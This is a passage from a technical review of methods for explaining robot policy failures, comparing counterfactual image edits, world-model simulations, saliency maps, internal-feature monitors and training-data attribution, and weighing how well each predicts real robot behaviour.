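- A shape halfway between a bowl and a block may restore the right action, but the effect may disappear when the program rounds it to a real shape.
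- If two concepts are each enough to cause the failure, a small change to either may have no effect, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow.

Peng and colleagues also suggest learning from similar tasks which concepts usually matter, and testing those first. A language model could make such guesses without extra training, but the available evidence is discouraging. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision-language models could correctly rank 500 pairs of conditions, each with one where the policy succeeded and one where it failed. Random guessing would be right half the time. Across three tasks, GPT-4o scored between 32% and 57%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 36% and 59%. Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its range to 49–57%.

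Newer models may do better, but a policy's weaknesses depend on its own training, which a picture of the scene doesn't show. Using a model's guesses to order the tests is therefore safer than using them to remove edits from the list, because a bad order only wastes time, while wrongly removing an edit can keep the search from finding the cause.

### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Adaptive search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, with 2,331 physical trials across three tasks. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera viewpoints. After each trial, a statistical model predicts the policy's score in every untested condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search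 then selects the condition expected to be most informative, such as the one with the most uncertain prediction.

One of their models, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the setting of factor i, such as table height, and σ² sets the overall scale. The model fits a separate length ℓᵢ for each factor during the search. If ℓᵢ is large, changing that factor has little effect on the score, so the fitted lengths show which factors matter.

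With a budget of 100 trials, adaptive selection typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random selection. That is useful when each trial takes a person's time, but it wouldn't make VIMA's trillions of combinations manageable.

The assumption that similar conditions give similar results suits table height better than colour or shape. A result at two inches helps predict the result at three inches, but a result with a striped object may not help predict the result with a spotted one. If the policy fails with only one of 81 colours, the model may not predict that failure until a trial uses that colour. Liao and colleagues aim to map performance across all conditions, so their method would need a different selection rule to find the smallest edit for one failed scene.

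*ROBOGATE* (2026) is closer to that goal. It runs simulated trials in two stages and concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, where small changes can reverse the outcome. It proposes two steps as future work, a version that repeatedly chooses the most uncertain conditions and a check of the simulated boundaries with 500 trials on a physical arm. The physical check matters because the study varies properties such as mass and friction that simulators may get wrong.

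For edited photographs, Majumdar and colleagues' fixed list of twelve changes required at least 4,800 generated images, including rejected attempts. Producing that many would take 16 hours at the speed Sun and colleagues measured. Majumdar and colleagues propose searching in rounds, starting with a few changes and then adding others similar to those with the worst predicted performance. This search could overlook a weakness unlike anything in the first round.

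### Training an agent to look for failures

Sagar and colleagues go further and train a second policy to find conditions in which the robot fails. Their system, RoboMD, was first released under the title *From Mystery to Mastery*. It needs some real or simulated rollouts to begin with, each labelled as a success or a failure. A network then turns the image and a short text description from each rollout into 512 numbers, which place it as a point in an abstract space. Training arranges the points by minimising a loss that includes

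Σ over pairs i, j: dᵢⱼ if the outcomes match, or max(0, m − dᵢⱼ) if they differ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points and m is a chosen margin. This pulls rollouts with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes at least m apart.

The second policy learns by reinforcement learning to move through this space towards failures. At each step, the program finds the nearest labelled rollout and rewards the policy if that rollout failed. It reduces the reward when the policy strays far from the labelled rollouts or repeats a choice. These steps need no new robot runs, so training uses few resources. After training, the policy can rank conditions by how likely they are to cause failure.

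RoboMD ranked 76% to 84% of the success–failure pairs correctly on the three tasks where the vision-language models did poorly. RoboMD had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the robot's own rollouts. On 21 variations not used in its training, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

The practice steps only reuse information from the labelled rollouts. If no rollout includes a transparent object, the nearest known result may be a poor guide to how the policy handles glass. Some points in the space also don't correspond to any physically possible scene. RoboMD looks for conditions that make the policy fail, so someone investigating a failed run would still have to search for the smallest change that restores success.

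RoboMD's extra machinery is hard to justify for a short list of variations. With 21 known variations, an engineer could run the robot ten times in each, which takes about two hours at 36 seconds per run. RoboMD makes more sense when variations combine or change continuously, or when the engineer can reuse the first rollouts to answer many later questions.

Sagar and colleagues also prove that this kind of search can locate the boundary between success and failure using a number of rollouts that grows only polynomially with the required precision. The proof assumes that the probability of failure changes smoothly across the space and that the search is rewarded for exploring uncertain conditions. The reward formula in their method does not include this exploration reward.

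### Saving the robot for the last tests

Policy queries take so little time that an investigator can use them to choose which edits to test in rollouts. In a simulator that renders images quickly, a program could query the policy on all 78,944 pairs of edits in VIMA in under an hour, plus rendering time. To find a restoring edit, it would rank the pairs by how closely the predicted actions match the user's demonstration and run rollouts for only the best few. To find a breaking edit, it would rank them by action drift.

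D'urso and colleagues reduced the work further in one task by checking only every tenth time step. They warn that such screening can miss hesitation and errors that grow later in the run. With real photographs, screening saves robot time but not editing time, because making an edited image takes hundreds of times longer than querying the policy.

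## Do edited images predict how the real robot behaves?

Quick tests on edited images can replace robot runs only if their results match what the robot would do in a real scene with the same edits. The quickest test measures how unfamiliar an edited image is to the policy. Others measure how much the edit changes the policy's predicted action, or let the policy act in a generated video that starts from the edited image. The most direct test is to build the edited scene and run the robot in it. Most published comparisons are of success rates over many runs rather than behavior in individual scenes.

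### How unfamiliar the image is

RoboART, the image-editing system by Majumdar and colleagues, predicts a policy's success rate in a changed scene without running the robot there. It assumes that a policy fails more often on images that its network represents as unlike its training images. From each observation o, the network computes an internal list of numbers, φ(o). The distance between an edited observation o and a training observation o′ is

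1 − φ(o)·φ(o′) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(o′)‖)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens. The anomaly score, s(o), is the average distance from o to its k nearest training observations. Majumdar and colleagues set k to 5 for one policy and 10 for the other.

A threshold, τ, determines which scores count as unfamiliar. RoboART sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives cut-offs from held-out data. If the policy succeeds at rate R in normal scenes, and n held-out images show such scenes, then τ is the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th smallest of their scores. With R = 0.65 and n = 70, τ is the 47th smallest. The 23 images above it, a third of the total, count as unfamiliar, which roughly matches the policy's 35% failure rate. The prediction for a changed scene is then

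predicted success rate = 1 − (share of edited images with s(o) > τ)

If 90 of 100 edited images score above τ, for example, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10%.

The threshold makes the number of unfamiliar images match the number of failures, but the robot may not fail on those particular images. So even if the predicted rates are accurate, a high score for a single edited image is weak evidence about whether the robot would fail in that scene.

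Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on two policies that grasp objects. One is a diffusion policy, which produces a short movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The other, a hybrid, also uses diffusion but leaves longer movements to a motion planner. Both learned from over 3,000 demonstrations on a pink mat under fixed lighting, and both succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials in normal conditions. Each policy then had at least 20 trials under each of the twelve changes, for a total of more than 500 physical trials.

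The table compares the predictions with the measured success rates. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the twelve changes in the same order as the measured success rates, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The error is the average difference between predicted and measured success rates. For the rows on real photographs, Majumdar and colleagues used photographs from the start of the physical trials instead of edited images.

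| Policy | Images for each change | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 100 edited | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | about 20 real | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion | 100 edited | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Diffusion | about 20 real | 0.8 | 0.21 |

Some error is unavoidable because 20 trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the measured rate will be off by about 0.09 on average by chance alone. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is close to that. Majumdar and colleagues describe even an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise, which seems too lenient for an average over twelve changes.

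RoboART's clearest success was predicting that a change in table height would affect the policy far more than a person standing close to the table. On the real robot, changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. An engineer might have expected the opposite, since the training data already varied where objects lay on the table. However, the edit for the height change recoloured the mat before zooming in on the table, so the policy's response to the new colour may be part of why RoboART predicted poor performance.

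Real photographs did not reduce the average error, but their small number and a change to the diffusion policy's threshold weaken this comparison. The usual threshold flagged most of the real photographs as unfamiliar, so Majumdar and colleagues recalculated it as if the policy's normal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. The edited images needed no such correction with the same k and the same number of training images. The real scenes may therefore have been less familiar to this policy than the edited versions of them.

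The predictions also depend on settings that an engineer would have to choose in advance. When Majumdar and colleagues varied k and the number of training images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. Their main results use settings that were among the best they tried. An engineer with a new policy would need physical trials to find out which settings work, but the method is meant to avoid such trials.

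### How far the predicted action moves

Action drift is a more direct measure, because it compares what the policy would do with the two images. D'urso and colleagues average it over a set T of moments in a run:

d = (1/|T|) Σ ‖N(aₜ(edited)) − N(aₜ(original))‖₂

Here aₜ is the action the policy predicts at moment t, and N rescales each number in the action according to how much it varies in the demonstrations. For example, if a gripper usually moves ten times as far sideways as vertically, an unexpected centimetre of vertical movement counts ten times as much as an unexpected centimetre of sideways movement.

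D'urso and colleagues tested whether drift predicts failure in two simulated tasks. In cube transfer, one arm picks up a cube and passes it to another arm. In cube stacking, a single arm puts one cube on top of another. They changed the appearance of the table and background, the lighting, the distractors near the target, and the surface under the objects. They tested each kind of change at four levels of severity and added six combinations, for a total of 22 conditions. The table gives the average success rates.

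| Task | Unchanged scene | Appearance | Lighting | Distractors | Surface | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 96% | 9% | 44% | 33% | 22% | 39% |
| Cube stacking | 90% | 71% | 57% | 0% | 41% | 3% |

Drift was a good guide to how often each policy failed. Across the 22 conditions, its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.95 for stacking and 0.88 for transfer. A general list of difficult changes would have been a poor guide to either policy, because the two have very different weaknesses.

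These correlations come from image pairs that the simulator rendered from the same stored scene, so the two images differed only in the intended way. The results therefore don't show how much drift an image editor's artefacts would cause, and D'urso and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot. Severity alone may also explain some of the correlation, since stronger changes to an image are likely to increase both drift and failure. Comparing drift with a simple count of altered pixels as predictors of failure would show how much the policy's response adds.

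Drift also provides only a ranking, whereas RoboART predicts a success rate. A drift of 0.4 can't be translated into a failure rate until someone has measured failures for that policy and task. In a scene where the policy already fails, high drift may even be desirable, because an edit that makes the policy succeed has to change its action.

### Letting the policy act in a generated video

A world model can extend the test from the opening image to a whole run. This network generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's intended movements.

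The system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* starts such runs from edited images. To check its predictions, the Gemini Robotics Team recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could. The study includes over 1,600 physical trials in normal and changed scenes, with eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. There were four kinds of change:

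- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy as a distractor
- a large soft toy as a distractor
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, with the instruction changed to match

For the policy version that did best in normal scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. With only four kinds of change, a correlation at least this high would occur about 7% of the time even if the predicted and real rates were unrelated.

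The team also calculated a rank-violation score, which penalises pairs of changes that the predictions put in the wrong order:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[predicted and real orders of i and j differ]

Rᵢ is the real success rate under change i, and n is the number of changes. A perfect order scores 0, and swapping two changes raises the score more when their real success rates are further apart. The score was 0.06, which is what one swapped pair would produce if its real success rates differed by 12 percentage points, so the predicted order was nearly right.

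The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones in both normal and changed scenes. An engineer could use these rates to decide which kind of change to work on first, but not to decide whether the robot succeeds often enough to be useful. The predictions also ranked different versions of the policy well when the change was a cloth or a toy. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to rank.

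A few tests concern individual scenes, which are closer to what a counterfactual explanation needs. In one generated run, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. These examples were selected, so they show that such predictions can come true but not how often.

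The generated videos have visible faults. Contact with small objects is difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. People also have to watch each eight-second run to judge whether it succeeded.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates 30-second runs and uses a vision-language model to score them from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on physical robots. Jeon and colleagues then edited 175 of the starting images to place the robot in eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room. People checked the edits by hand and kept 746. Scores in these settings still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena results.

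This second figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the RoboArena results come from unedited scenes. It shows that the policies kept roughly the same order after the edit, but not that they would keep it in a real mine. The correlation would also be high if the world model and policies ignored the new background completely. In a sample of about 100 runs, the automatic scores were also about one point higher on average than human scores, and some runs received high scores although the scene had hardly changed.

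### Do world models reproduce the effect of a change?

A world model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about why they fail or which changes make them fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for these errors. One test, which resembles a search for breaking edits, used pairs of similar scenes that differed in an object's position, orientation or size. The pairs were chosen because a policy's success rate dropped from one scene to the other in an ordinary simulator, and the test checked whether the world models reproduced that drop.

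Edited images mostly did not predict how the robot behaved in tests in the RoboTwin simulation environment, where 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in the policy's performance. Suppose that moving a basket cuts a policy's success rate from 80% to 30%, but the world model predicts a fall from 80% to 70%. The prediction is in the right direction, but an investigator would conclude that the basket's position hardly matters. The test used simulated scenes and changes to geometry, so edits to colour or material on a real robot might give different results.

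The world models also often generated the wrong kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues distinguish planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In RoboTwin, the world models' rates for these two types were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best tracked the policies' success rates, were also poor at reproducing how policies differ in the stage of the task at which they fail. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference run but tried to grasp the basket in the generated run, so an engineer who saw only the generated run would try to fix the wrong problem.

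Other studies found world models that make tasks too easy, the opposite of the bias in the Veo system. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies made more progress in both of the world models tested than on the physical robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a simulator and found that a baseline world model often showed the task being completed after a failed grasp. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video in which the robot lifts a milk carton when the lift should have failed, and suggests the cause is training data that consists mostly of successes.

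Training a world model on failures reduces how much it overestimates the robot's success rate, but doesn't eliminate the error. In *ProWorld* (2026), the line fitted to the results of a world model trained without failure data gives a predicted success rate of about 26% when the real rate is 10%. Adding failure data lowers that prediction to about 19%.

A world model that overestimates success can hide an edit that would make the real robot fail. It can also make an ineffective edit appear to fix a failure. Comparing success rates before and after the edit would cancel this bias only if it were the same in both cases. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it often isn't, since the world models also shrink the difference between the two rates.

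An edit may also make the world model's predictions less accurate. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) used world models to plan actions and found that, with most of them, planning succeeded much less often after even mild changes to properties such as colour, shape, size or background. If a generated run fails after an edit makes a mug ceramic, the policy may have chosen a bad action, or the world model may have predicted the result of a good action incorrectly. One way to tell is to replay the actions from a recorded successful run in the edited scene. If the generated mug still slips from the gripper, and the edit should not have affected the grasp, the error is in the world model.

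### Building the edited scene

Physical reconstruction avoids these faults, and two studies have used it to test individual counterfactuals. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, worked with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Its gripper moves from object to object towards a red cube but stops if the next gap is too wide. They trained an image generator to find small edits that would let the arm finish, using the loss

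0.8 L_image + 0.1 L_realism + 0.1 L_goal

The first term penalises differences from the original image, the second penalises images that look generated, and the third penalises any remaining distance to the goal.

In one scene where the arm had failed, the generator added a green cube in the gap before the red one. When Smith and Ramamoorthy put a real green cube there, the arm reached its target. The other counterfactuals they tried also worked, including one that added two objects.

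The physical test was useful because the generator had learned from a neural network that imitated the controller, not from the controller itself. Smith and Ramamoorthy needed the imitation because the controller uses edge detection and thresholds, which do not provide the gradients that training requires. An edit that worked on the imitation might have failed on the original. However, they already knew the controller's rule about gaps, and they do not report how many trials they ran. The experiment therefore confirms that the generator can find a known cause, but it is not evidence that the method can uncover an unknown weakness in a learned policy.

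Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, studied a learned policy, although its input is not a camera image. Their TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, uses a laser sensor to measure the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions. A search program places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot until the policy chooses a speed and a turn within a requested range. Where a virtual object is closer than the real surroundings, its distance replaces the measured one:

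dᵢ = min(bᵢ, cᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the measured distance in direction i and cᵢ is the distance to the virtual object. This rule can only add obstacles, so a person can reproduce the result with cardboard boxes.

In the first test, the way to the goal was clear, and Remman and Lekkas asked what would make the robot reverse. The counterfactuals they show all put an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a box there, the robot began by reversing.

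In the second test, a large box stood in front of the robot, which reversed away from it. Remman and Lekkas asked what would make the robot drive forward, hoping to make it crash. One counterfactual added more obstacles in front of the robot. This seems illogical, but when they placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, the robot did move forward. It then made a few small movements back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes.

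The counterfactual correctly predicted the policy's first action but wrongly predicted a crash. Someone who screened counterfactuals for common sense would probably have discarded it and missed a real oddity in the policy's behaviour. However, each of the two tests used a single reconstruction, so they don't show how reliable the method is.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that cause failures in simulation. In tests, such shapes also caused failures on real robots. A new shape also changes how the gripper can hold the object, so these failures may not come from appearance alone.

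### What a single image cannot show

RoboART uses only images from the start of a run, which directly determine only the first of the diffusion policy's movements. A run can include up to 30 movements of one second each. A policy may reach correctly towards a mug of an unfamiliar colour, then fail when the gripper covers part of it. Measuring drift throughout a demonstration would catch some of these late errors, but not those that build up gradually.

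A large change in the first action can also be harmless, because the policy may correct it. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters to let policies react to new images when evaluating them with a world model. They generated two kinds of video from the same starting scenes for seven versions of a policy that clears a table. One kind replayed the actions recorded on the real robot, and the other let the policy react to the generated images. They compared the success rates in each kind of video with those of the real runs.

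| Task | Correlation with recorded actions | Correlation when the policy reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the table, as in the world model's training data | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| The same objects with their destinations swapped | 0.962 | 0.870 |

Letting the policy react made the predictions slightly better on the familiar task but worse on the unfamiliar one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that on the familiar task, the policy can adjust when the generated scene drifts, whereas recorded actions stay fixed. A run from an edited image is usually closer to the unfamiliar task, so a complete generated run may not be more accurate than a simpler test. As a second check, Tseng and colleagues have the model estimate the robot's actions from the generated images, and the program stops the run if the estimates differ too much from the actions the policy chose.

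High drift can also mean that the policy has switched to another good action. Suppose it passes an obstacle on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half. Two queries with the same unedited image would then disagree half the time, and the drift would be large. Averaging the actions would be worse, since the average of left and right leads straight into the obstacle. For policies that act partly at random, D'urso and colleagues recommend estimating drift from several predicted actions or from summaries of their distribution.

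None of the image-based tests can detect an invisible cause. For example, filling an opaque mug with sand changes neither the anomaly score nor the action drift at the start of the run, and a world model that starts from an image of the mug has no information about the extra weight. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using a physics simulator for such cases, if its images are realistic enough. Otherwise, an investigator has to fill the mug and run the robot.

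## What do edits show that saliency maps and internal features do not?

An investigator has to choose a concept to change before editing an image. Other explanation methods start from image regions, activity inside the network or the training data, so they can point to causes that nobody had thought of. But they leave some uncertainty, which varies by method, about what the robot would have done in another scene.

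### What a bright region means

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the camera image, brightest in the regions that matter most to the policy's output. Some methods compute it by hiding or blurring small regions and measuring how much the output changes, while others use the network's gradients or attention weights.

Researchers use these maps to explain both failure and success. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) used one to study why Octo, a policy trained on real robot data, did badly in a simulator. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps in which walls and countertops receive little attention, and concludes that its policy is strongly immune to visual distractors.

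Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such conclusions. In 11 papers on game-playing agents, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took a bright region to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

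Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind, and none held up. They based the hypotheses on what saliency maps seemed to show as their own agents played the Atari games Breakout and Amidar, rather than retesting the 46 published claims. For the tests, they used ToyBox, a version of the games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game itself therefore drew each altered image, whereas blurring part of an image creates a patch the agent would never see in play.

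The first concerned Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. The map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved left and grew when they moved right.

In saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate the board. Atrey and colleagues reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, so the score did influence its behaviour. But the maps looked much the same throughout, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04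 to 0.27), so the maps could not be used to predict which edits would do the most harm.

Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become brighter as they approached. But in 1,000 frames of play, brightness had no consistent relationship with distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The Breakout test measured how bright the tunnel was on the saliency map, but did not measure where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the map was poor evidence that the agent was aiming at tunnels, though the agent may still have aimed at some. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

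### Maps of robot policies

An experiment could check the claim in *WorldGuide*. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on other policies in *VLA-Trace*. In simulated two-step tasks, 63% of π0.5's attention to the image and 59% of OpenVLA's fell on the robot and the relevant objects. Yet masking the background lowered the average success rate of every policy they tested. Low attention to the background is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores it.

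In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build a saliency map by editing the image. They blur a random selection of image regions, record the squared change in the predicted action, and repeat this 100 times. A region's score is the average squared change over the trials that blurred it. When they altered irrelevant parts of the scene, changes in these maps correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. Each map takes about 5.2 seconds to compute, while a single policy query takes 0.08 seconds.

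Zhang and colleagues also calculated the share of the most influential regions that were irrelevant to the task. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate. The correlation was weaker under the four other definitions of "most influential" that they tried.

Even a map made this way identifies a region, not a concept, and the same is true of the highlights on Olson and colleagues' game frames. Testing one property of an object therefore still requires an edit.

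### Features inside the network

Ahmed and colleagues search the network's internal activity for the cause of a failure. Each number in a network layer mixes many quantities, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. For OpenVLA, about 50 of 16,384 features are active at a time. A program then compares the features with recorded facts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a fact if the fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the name must pass the same test on new runs.

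During a run, a monitor tracks whether each named feature is on, how often it has been on recently and how often it switches. These measurements form a list z, and the failure score at step t is a weighted sum:

sₜ = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ zₜⱼ

The weights w come from training on successful and failed runs. Because the score is a sum, its difference from the average score in successful runs splits exactly into one term per measurement:

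sₜ − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zₜⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here s̄ and z̄ⱼ are averages over frames from successful runs. If a measurement has a weight of 2 and averages 0.2 in those runs, a rise to 0.7 adds 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1 to the score. A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with that name.

In one OpenVLA failure where the gripper closed short of the bowl, the alarm went off at step 66, 32 steps after the run had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. No feature for a grasped bowl ever activated. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this pattern as an early decision to close the gripper rather than a poor estimate of the bowl's position. The largest share of the evidence, 32%, came from normally always-active features being inactive, which is harder to interpret.

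The monitor detects failures well in simulation. Accuracy is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares this monitor with one that uses all the layer's activity without naming any features.

| Policy and setting | Named features | All activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of simulated tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
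| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On π0.5 in simulation, the named features also cut false alarms from 6% of successful runs to 3%. The results on the physical robot are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. The operator ended each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little of each failure.

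The explanations are much less reliable than the alarms. A language model writes a diagnosis from the monitor's record. The diagnosis had the correct type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored on the physical robot's pot-and-lid task.

Ahmed and colleagues test some named concepts by intervention, but only in simulation and only for concepts that describe the robot's next action. They fix a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and watch how the arm moves. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, fixing a feature named for movement in one direction had the opposite effect, cutting the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, even though the name was a good predictor of the movement.

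The 14 concepts did not include closing the gripper, and the experiments did not test whether turning a feature off would have prevented a failure. Saying that the network decided to close the gripper early therefore describes what happened inside it, but does not prove that this caused the failure. An investigator could test this by holding the closing feature off in the same scene and checking whether the gripper stays open until it reaches the bowl.

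### Tracing a failure to the training data

Cupid, a method introduced in *CUPID* (2025), estimates how each training demonstration affects the policy's success rate. It does this without retraining the policy for every demonstration. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change the trained network. For a recorded pair of observation s and action a, the influence on a later action a′ in situation s′ is

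−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, ℓ is the training loss on the recorded pair, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive result means giving the pair more weight in training would make the later action more probable. Cupid adds up these influences over whole runs, counting successful runs as +1 and failed runs as −1. A demonstration that mainly made the actions in failed runs more probable gets a low score.

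In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) reports a test of Cupid called Bookshelf, in which a robot arm has to take a particular book off a shelf. A horizontal pull works if the book is alone, but if another book is lying on top, the robot has to pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations contain equal numbers of both movements, but they are unevenly distributed between two backgrounds.

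| Correct movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal pull (book alone) | 60 | 0 |
| Vertical pull (book on top) | 20 | 40 |

Three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. The policy succeeded in only 44% of 25 test runs with a white background, because it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish the situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed. Discarding demonstrations with a stacked book would make the problem worse, because they teach the vertical pull. Cupid instead identified the horizontal pulls with a white background as harmful. After Cupid rebalanced the data, a policy newly trained on it succeeded in 84% of runs.

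Cupid ranks demonstrations but doesn't identify the white background. Agia could identify it because the experiment was designed to link background and movement. With ordinary data, an engineer would have to work out what the harmful demonstrations have in common. The ranking also reflects average performance over many runs, so it may not explain a particular failure. Calculating it for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

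### Comparing the methods on one failure

Suppose the Bookshelf robot pulls horizontally and the upper book falls. The table shows what each method could establish if the white background was the cause.

| Method | Input | Claim it could support | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map made by blurring | Camera images | Blurring the background changes the predicted pull | Policy queries | Which property of the background matters |
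| Sparse features | Network activity from successful and failed runs | A feature for the horizontal pull raised the alarm; fixing its value can test whether it moves the arm | The network's internal activity | What in the scene turned the feature on |
| Cupid | Demonstrations, and runs with known outcomes | Removing certain demonstrations would raise average success | Network weights, gradients and training data | What those demonstrations have in common |
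| Image edit | Camera images and a concept to change | With a dark background, the policy would have pulled vertically | Policy queries, and a rollout to confirm success | Unlisted or invisible causes, and how training produced the problem |

An image edit can also test an explanation that another method suggests. For example, the background could be changed to dark with both books left in place. The policy should then pull vertically if the background determines the pull, but fail again if it cannot handle stacked books. Agia's tests kept the background white, so they did not make this comparison.

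Removing the upper book would be a misleading test. The robot would succeed under either explanation, because a horizontal pull is correct for a single book. A search that checked only for success could count this as a restoring edit and attribute the failure to the stacked book, as Demo-SCORE did. DFA, the search method of Peng and colleagues, should reject the edit, because the robot's horizontal pull would not match the user's vertical one.

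Edits can also be combined with a record of the network's features. If changing a bowl's colour stops the early grasp and also keeps the closing feature off, the investigator has linked the colour to both the grasp and a feature inside the network, which neither method could do alone.

### Causes that an edit cannot show

In another of Agia's experiments, TuckBox, a robot has to move a box under a shelf. It learned from 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up first. For the test, the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable but left the box looking the same. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time.

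An image editor had nothing to change. Demo-SCORE could not run either, because it needs successful runs for comparison. Cupid traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. It did not show that the weight had moved, but an engineer could fix the problem without knowing this.

To study how information travels through the network, Shi and colleagues blocked the connections that π0.5 uses to access the image or the text while it generates an action. Blocking access to the image reduced success to between 0% and 4% in four groups of simulated tasks. When they blocked access to the text, success stayed within two percentage points of normal in three groups but fell from 93.5% to 39% in the fourth, which has longer tasks. Editing the image would not isolate the action-generation stage, because the network has already combined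 the image and the text by then. Shi and colleagues caution that failures caused by blocking connections may differ from those in normal use.

A visible cause, such as a reflection on the table, may also be missing from the investigator's list. The map made by blurring can still highlight that part of the image, and the investigator can then add the reflection to the list and edit it.

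## Do counterfactuals help people find the cause of a failure?

A restoring edit helps with diagnosis only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion. Researchers have tested this mainly with computer games and simulated robots, by comparing how well people identify what went wrong when they have counterfactual images and when they don't. People usually did better with the images, but the tests were easier than diagnosing a robot at home would be.

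### What people get wrong without help

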